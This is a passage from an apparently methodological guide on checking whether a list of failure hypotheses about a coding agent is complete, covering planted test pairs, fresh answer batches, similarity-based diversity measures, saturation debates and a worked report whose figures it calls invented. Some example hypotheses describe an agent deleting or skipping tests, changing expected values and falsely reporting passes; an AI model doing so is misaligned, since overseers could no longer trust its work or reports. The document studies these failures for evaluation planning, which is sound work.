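A team can also test its matching on pairs whose right answer it knows. It adds paraphrases of some hypotheses to the list, along with pairs that look alike but differ under the rule, such as "the model refuses too often" and "the model refuses too rarely". The people or software doing the merging shouldn't be told which entries are planted. The team must remove these entries before counting, because a paraphrase of a singleton would turn it into a doubleton.

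If the software fails to merge 8 of 40 planted paraphrases, its missed-merge rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from 9% to 36%. Even if it keeps all 40 planted distinct pairs apart, its false-merge rate could be as high as 7%. Showing that the false-merge rate is below 1 in 1,000, the limit calculated earlier for a list of 100 hypotheses, would take about 3,000 distinct pairs without a false merge.

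The team can get that many by planting 30 hypotheses that certainly don't belong on the list, since each one pairs with each of the 100 real ones. But most of these pairs will be easy, and they aren't independent. They help detect a threshold that is far too loose, while the difficult pairs show which distinctions the software can't make.

Yang and colleagues have already used planted material, in their case variants of product ideas, to test embeddings. Spangher and colleagues plant known rules to check a different measure, of whether one model can work out another model's instructions. Planted pairs can still be misleading if they don't resemble the real answers. A language model's paraphrase may share more words with the original than two strangers' answers would share with each other, so the measured missed-merge rate would be too low.

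A more ambitious check is to run the whole procedure on a question with a known set of answers. McCabe and colleagues assembled 131 questions, some with hundreds of acceptable kinds of answer and one with 722. A team could ask its model one of these, merge the answers with its own software, and compare the estimated total with the known one. If the estimate is too low, the software may be merging too much, or there may be answers the model would never give.

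### Collecting a fresh batch

All of these checks use the original list, so the team has to collect more answers to test the claim itself. Before collecting them, it should say how many new classes would contradict the claim. If coverage is really 91%, there is only about a 3% chance that nine or more of the next 50 answers will be new, so the team could treat nine or more as a failed test.

One batch should come from the original sources and another from a different source, such as support staff who handle user complaints. Judges should receive the two batches shuffled together, with their sources hidden, and assign each answer to an existing class or mark it as new. Otherwise, a judge who knows that the team hopes to be finished may be too quick to call an answer a repeat. Style could still reveal the source, especially if one batch comes from a language model.

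Suppose 6 of 50 answers from the original sources are new, and 12 of 50 from the support staff. The first result fits the claim. The second contradicts 91% coverage for answers from support staff, because the 95% interval for new answers is 13% to 38%, above the 9% that the claim allows. With only 50 answers from each source, the difference between the sources could still be due to chance.

Testing with both the original sources and a new one helps explain a failed test. If the original sources also produce many new classes, the coverage estimate was wrong. If only the new source does, the estimate may have been right for people like those the team had already asked. The new source has blind spots too, and may share some with the original sources.

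### Measuring diversity without a threshold

At a threshold of 0.80, software merges two hypotheses with a similarity of 0.80 and separates two with a similarity of 0.79. In 2012, Leinster and Cobbold proposed a family of diversity measures that use the similarities directly. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) gives the formula as

D = [Σ p_i (Σ Z_ij p_j)^(q−1)]^(1/(1−q)),

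where the outer sum is over i and the inner one over j. The frequency of hypothesis i is p_i, and Z_ij is the similarity of hypotheses i and j, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The order q sets how much weight rare hypotheses receive, with higher orders giving them less. At order 2, the formula simplifies to

D = 1 / Σ p_i Z_ij p_j,

with the sum over all i and j. The sum is the average similarity of two hypotheses drawn at random, when the same one can come up twice.

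For four equally frequent hypotheses with a similarity of 0.8 between every two, drawing twice with replacement gives 16 possible ordered pairs, four of which match a hypothesis with itself. The average similarity is (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.8)/16, or 0.85, so D is 1/0.85, or about 1.18. Merging hypotheses whose similarity reaches a threshold would give one class at a threshold of 0.80 and four at 0.81. If the similarity fell from 0.80 to 0.79, D would rise only to about 1.19.

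*Spread* (2012) explains that D always lies between 1 and the number of items, so it can be read as an effective number. If the four hypotheses had nothing in common, D would be 4, the same as the *Hill number*, an older measure that ignores similarity. According to the 2026 paper on image generation, the Hill number is always the smaller of the two, but in this example it is the larger.

Similarities can also be computed without an encoder. One option in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) is the share of traits on which two species agree. If hypotheses were recorded in a form with five fields, such as cause and remedy, two that agree on three fields would have a similarity of 0.6. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) also allows similarity to be based on a taxonomic tree, which would combine several levels in one number. Suppose hypotheses in the same middle class have a similarity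 of 2/3 and those that share only a broad class have 1/3. Deleting a test, skipping a test, changing its expected value and falsely reporting a pass would then count as 1.6 failures, compared with one, two or four at the broad, middle or finest level. But 2/3 and 1/3 are as arbitrary as a threshold.

The related *Vendi score* also starts from a table of similarities. The software divides the table by the number of items and computes its eigenvalues, which add up to 1 and describe how the variation is spread over independent directions. *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines the score as the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy, −Σ λ ln λ. Four identical hypotheses have a single non-zero eigenvalue and a score of 1, while four with nothing in common have four equal eigenvalues and a score of 4. If every pair has a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and the score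 is about 1.80. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other orders. At order 2 the score is 1/Σ λ², or about 1.37 for the same hypotheses. Three reasonable measures thus give 1.18, 1.37 and 1.80 for the same four hypotheses and the same similarities.

The choice of similarity function matters even more. If hypotheses are equally frequent and the average similarity between different ones is s, the order-2 measure can't exceed 1/s, however long the list is. Pairs of student ideas in the study by Terwiesch and colleagues had an average similarity of 0.22, so thousands of such ideas would count as at most about 4.5, which is useless as a count of ideas. The team would first have to rescale the scores so that unrelated texts have a similarity near zero, and the result would then depend on how they rescaled them.

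In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 diversity measures, including the Vendi score, correctly ranked sets of 10,000 items. The sets varied in how many categories they contained, how evenly the items were spread over them, and how different the categories were. Six measures ranked the sets reliably on simulated data, but none met the same standard on sentences from Wikipedia. On those sentences, the Vendi score had an average correlation of 0.77 with the correct order, and the best measure, which treats the texts as a network, had 0.88.

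Su and colleagues advise against one of the most popular measures, the average distance between pairs. Their advice also applies to the order-2 measure with unscaled cosine similarity, because it always ranks equal-length lists in the same order as that average. Some results also changed with the encoder. The study didn't test whether the scores were right as absolute numbers, as they would need to be for a count of failures.

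These measures can still help check that a comparison between two lists doesn't depend on a threshold. They can't support a claim of completeness, because they describe only the hypotheses on the list. If nobody has mentioned leaked passwords, for example, you can't tell from the score that anything is missing.

### When saturation is the wrong standard

Braun and Clarke (2021), in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, reject saturation as a standard for reflexive thematic analysis, the method they use. Researchers using it interpret what people say and keep changing their codes as their understanding develops, so a code can split, merge with another or disappear. On this view, meaning comes partly from the researcher, so a new reading of the same interviews is always possible and the analysis never reaches a point where nothing new remains.

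Braun and Clarke also criticise claims of saturation in studies that do use fixed codes. They suspect that broad codes make saturation easier to reach, and give the example of a code called "experimentation", which covered any mention of research on patients, real or perceived. If researchers turn their interview questions into themes, saturation becomes almost inevitable because they had the themes before anyone answered.

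A team still has to decide when to stop, as Braun and Clarke accept. They suggest setting a provisional range for the number of participants, then deciding during data collection whether the material is rich enough for the research question. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* (2025) likewise says it is a misperception that qualitative research requires saturation, and suggests asking how much relevant information the sample holds.

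How far the objection applies to failure hypotheses depends on the merge rule. An engineer can check whether one test detects both a deleted test and a skipped one, and reinterpreting the two statements won't change the result. Braun and Clarke themselves allow that saturation may be reasonable when questions are structured, participants are similar and codes are concrete. A hypothesis that workers will slowly lose confidence in their own judgment is different, because deciding what it shares with other hypotheses requires interpretation. For such hypotheses, a team would do better to explain why it stopped than to report a coverage percentage.

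Braun and Clarke ask researchers who study saturation to define a code, give examples, and justify every numerical criterion. Even teams that use fixed rules can do this.

### A worked report

A report on the 100 hypotheses about the coding agent could contain the following entries. All figures are invented, and the audit and fresh batches are those described above.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One statement of how the agent could fail, as its author wrote it; 100 in total |
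| Sources | Engineers writing alone, and separate runs of one language model |
| Merge rule | Same class if the same test is the first on the dated list that would detect both |
| Main level | Middle: 30 classes, 91% coverage before correction |
| Other levels | Broad: 6 classes, 100%; fine: 80 classes, 32% |
| Planted pairs | 8 of 40 paraphrases missed; 0 of 40 distinct pairs merged |
| Audit | 2 of 9 singletons had a match; 2 of 45 other hypotheses belonged alone |
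| Corrected coverage | 89%; 82% to 91% allowing for merging errors, 72% to almost 100% allowing for chance as well |
| Corrected Chao1 | At least about 40 classes; 35 to 61 allowing for merging errors |
| Fresh batches | Original sources: 6 of 50 new; support staff: 12 of 50 new |

The corrected Chao1 uses 32 classes, 11 singletons and 6 doubletons, which gives 32 + (11 × 10)/(2 × 7), or about 40.

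With these results, the team could write: "About nine in ten further answers from our engineers and this model would fall under a test already on our list, although the true share could be as low as seven in ten. For support staff, the share is about three in four. We do not claim completeness at the fine level, where most further answers would be new."
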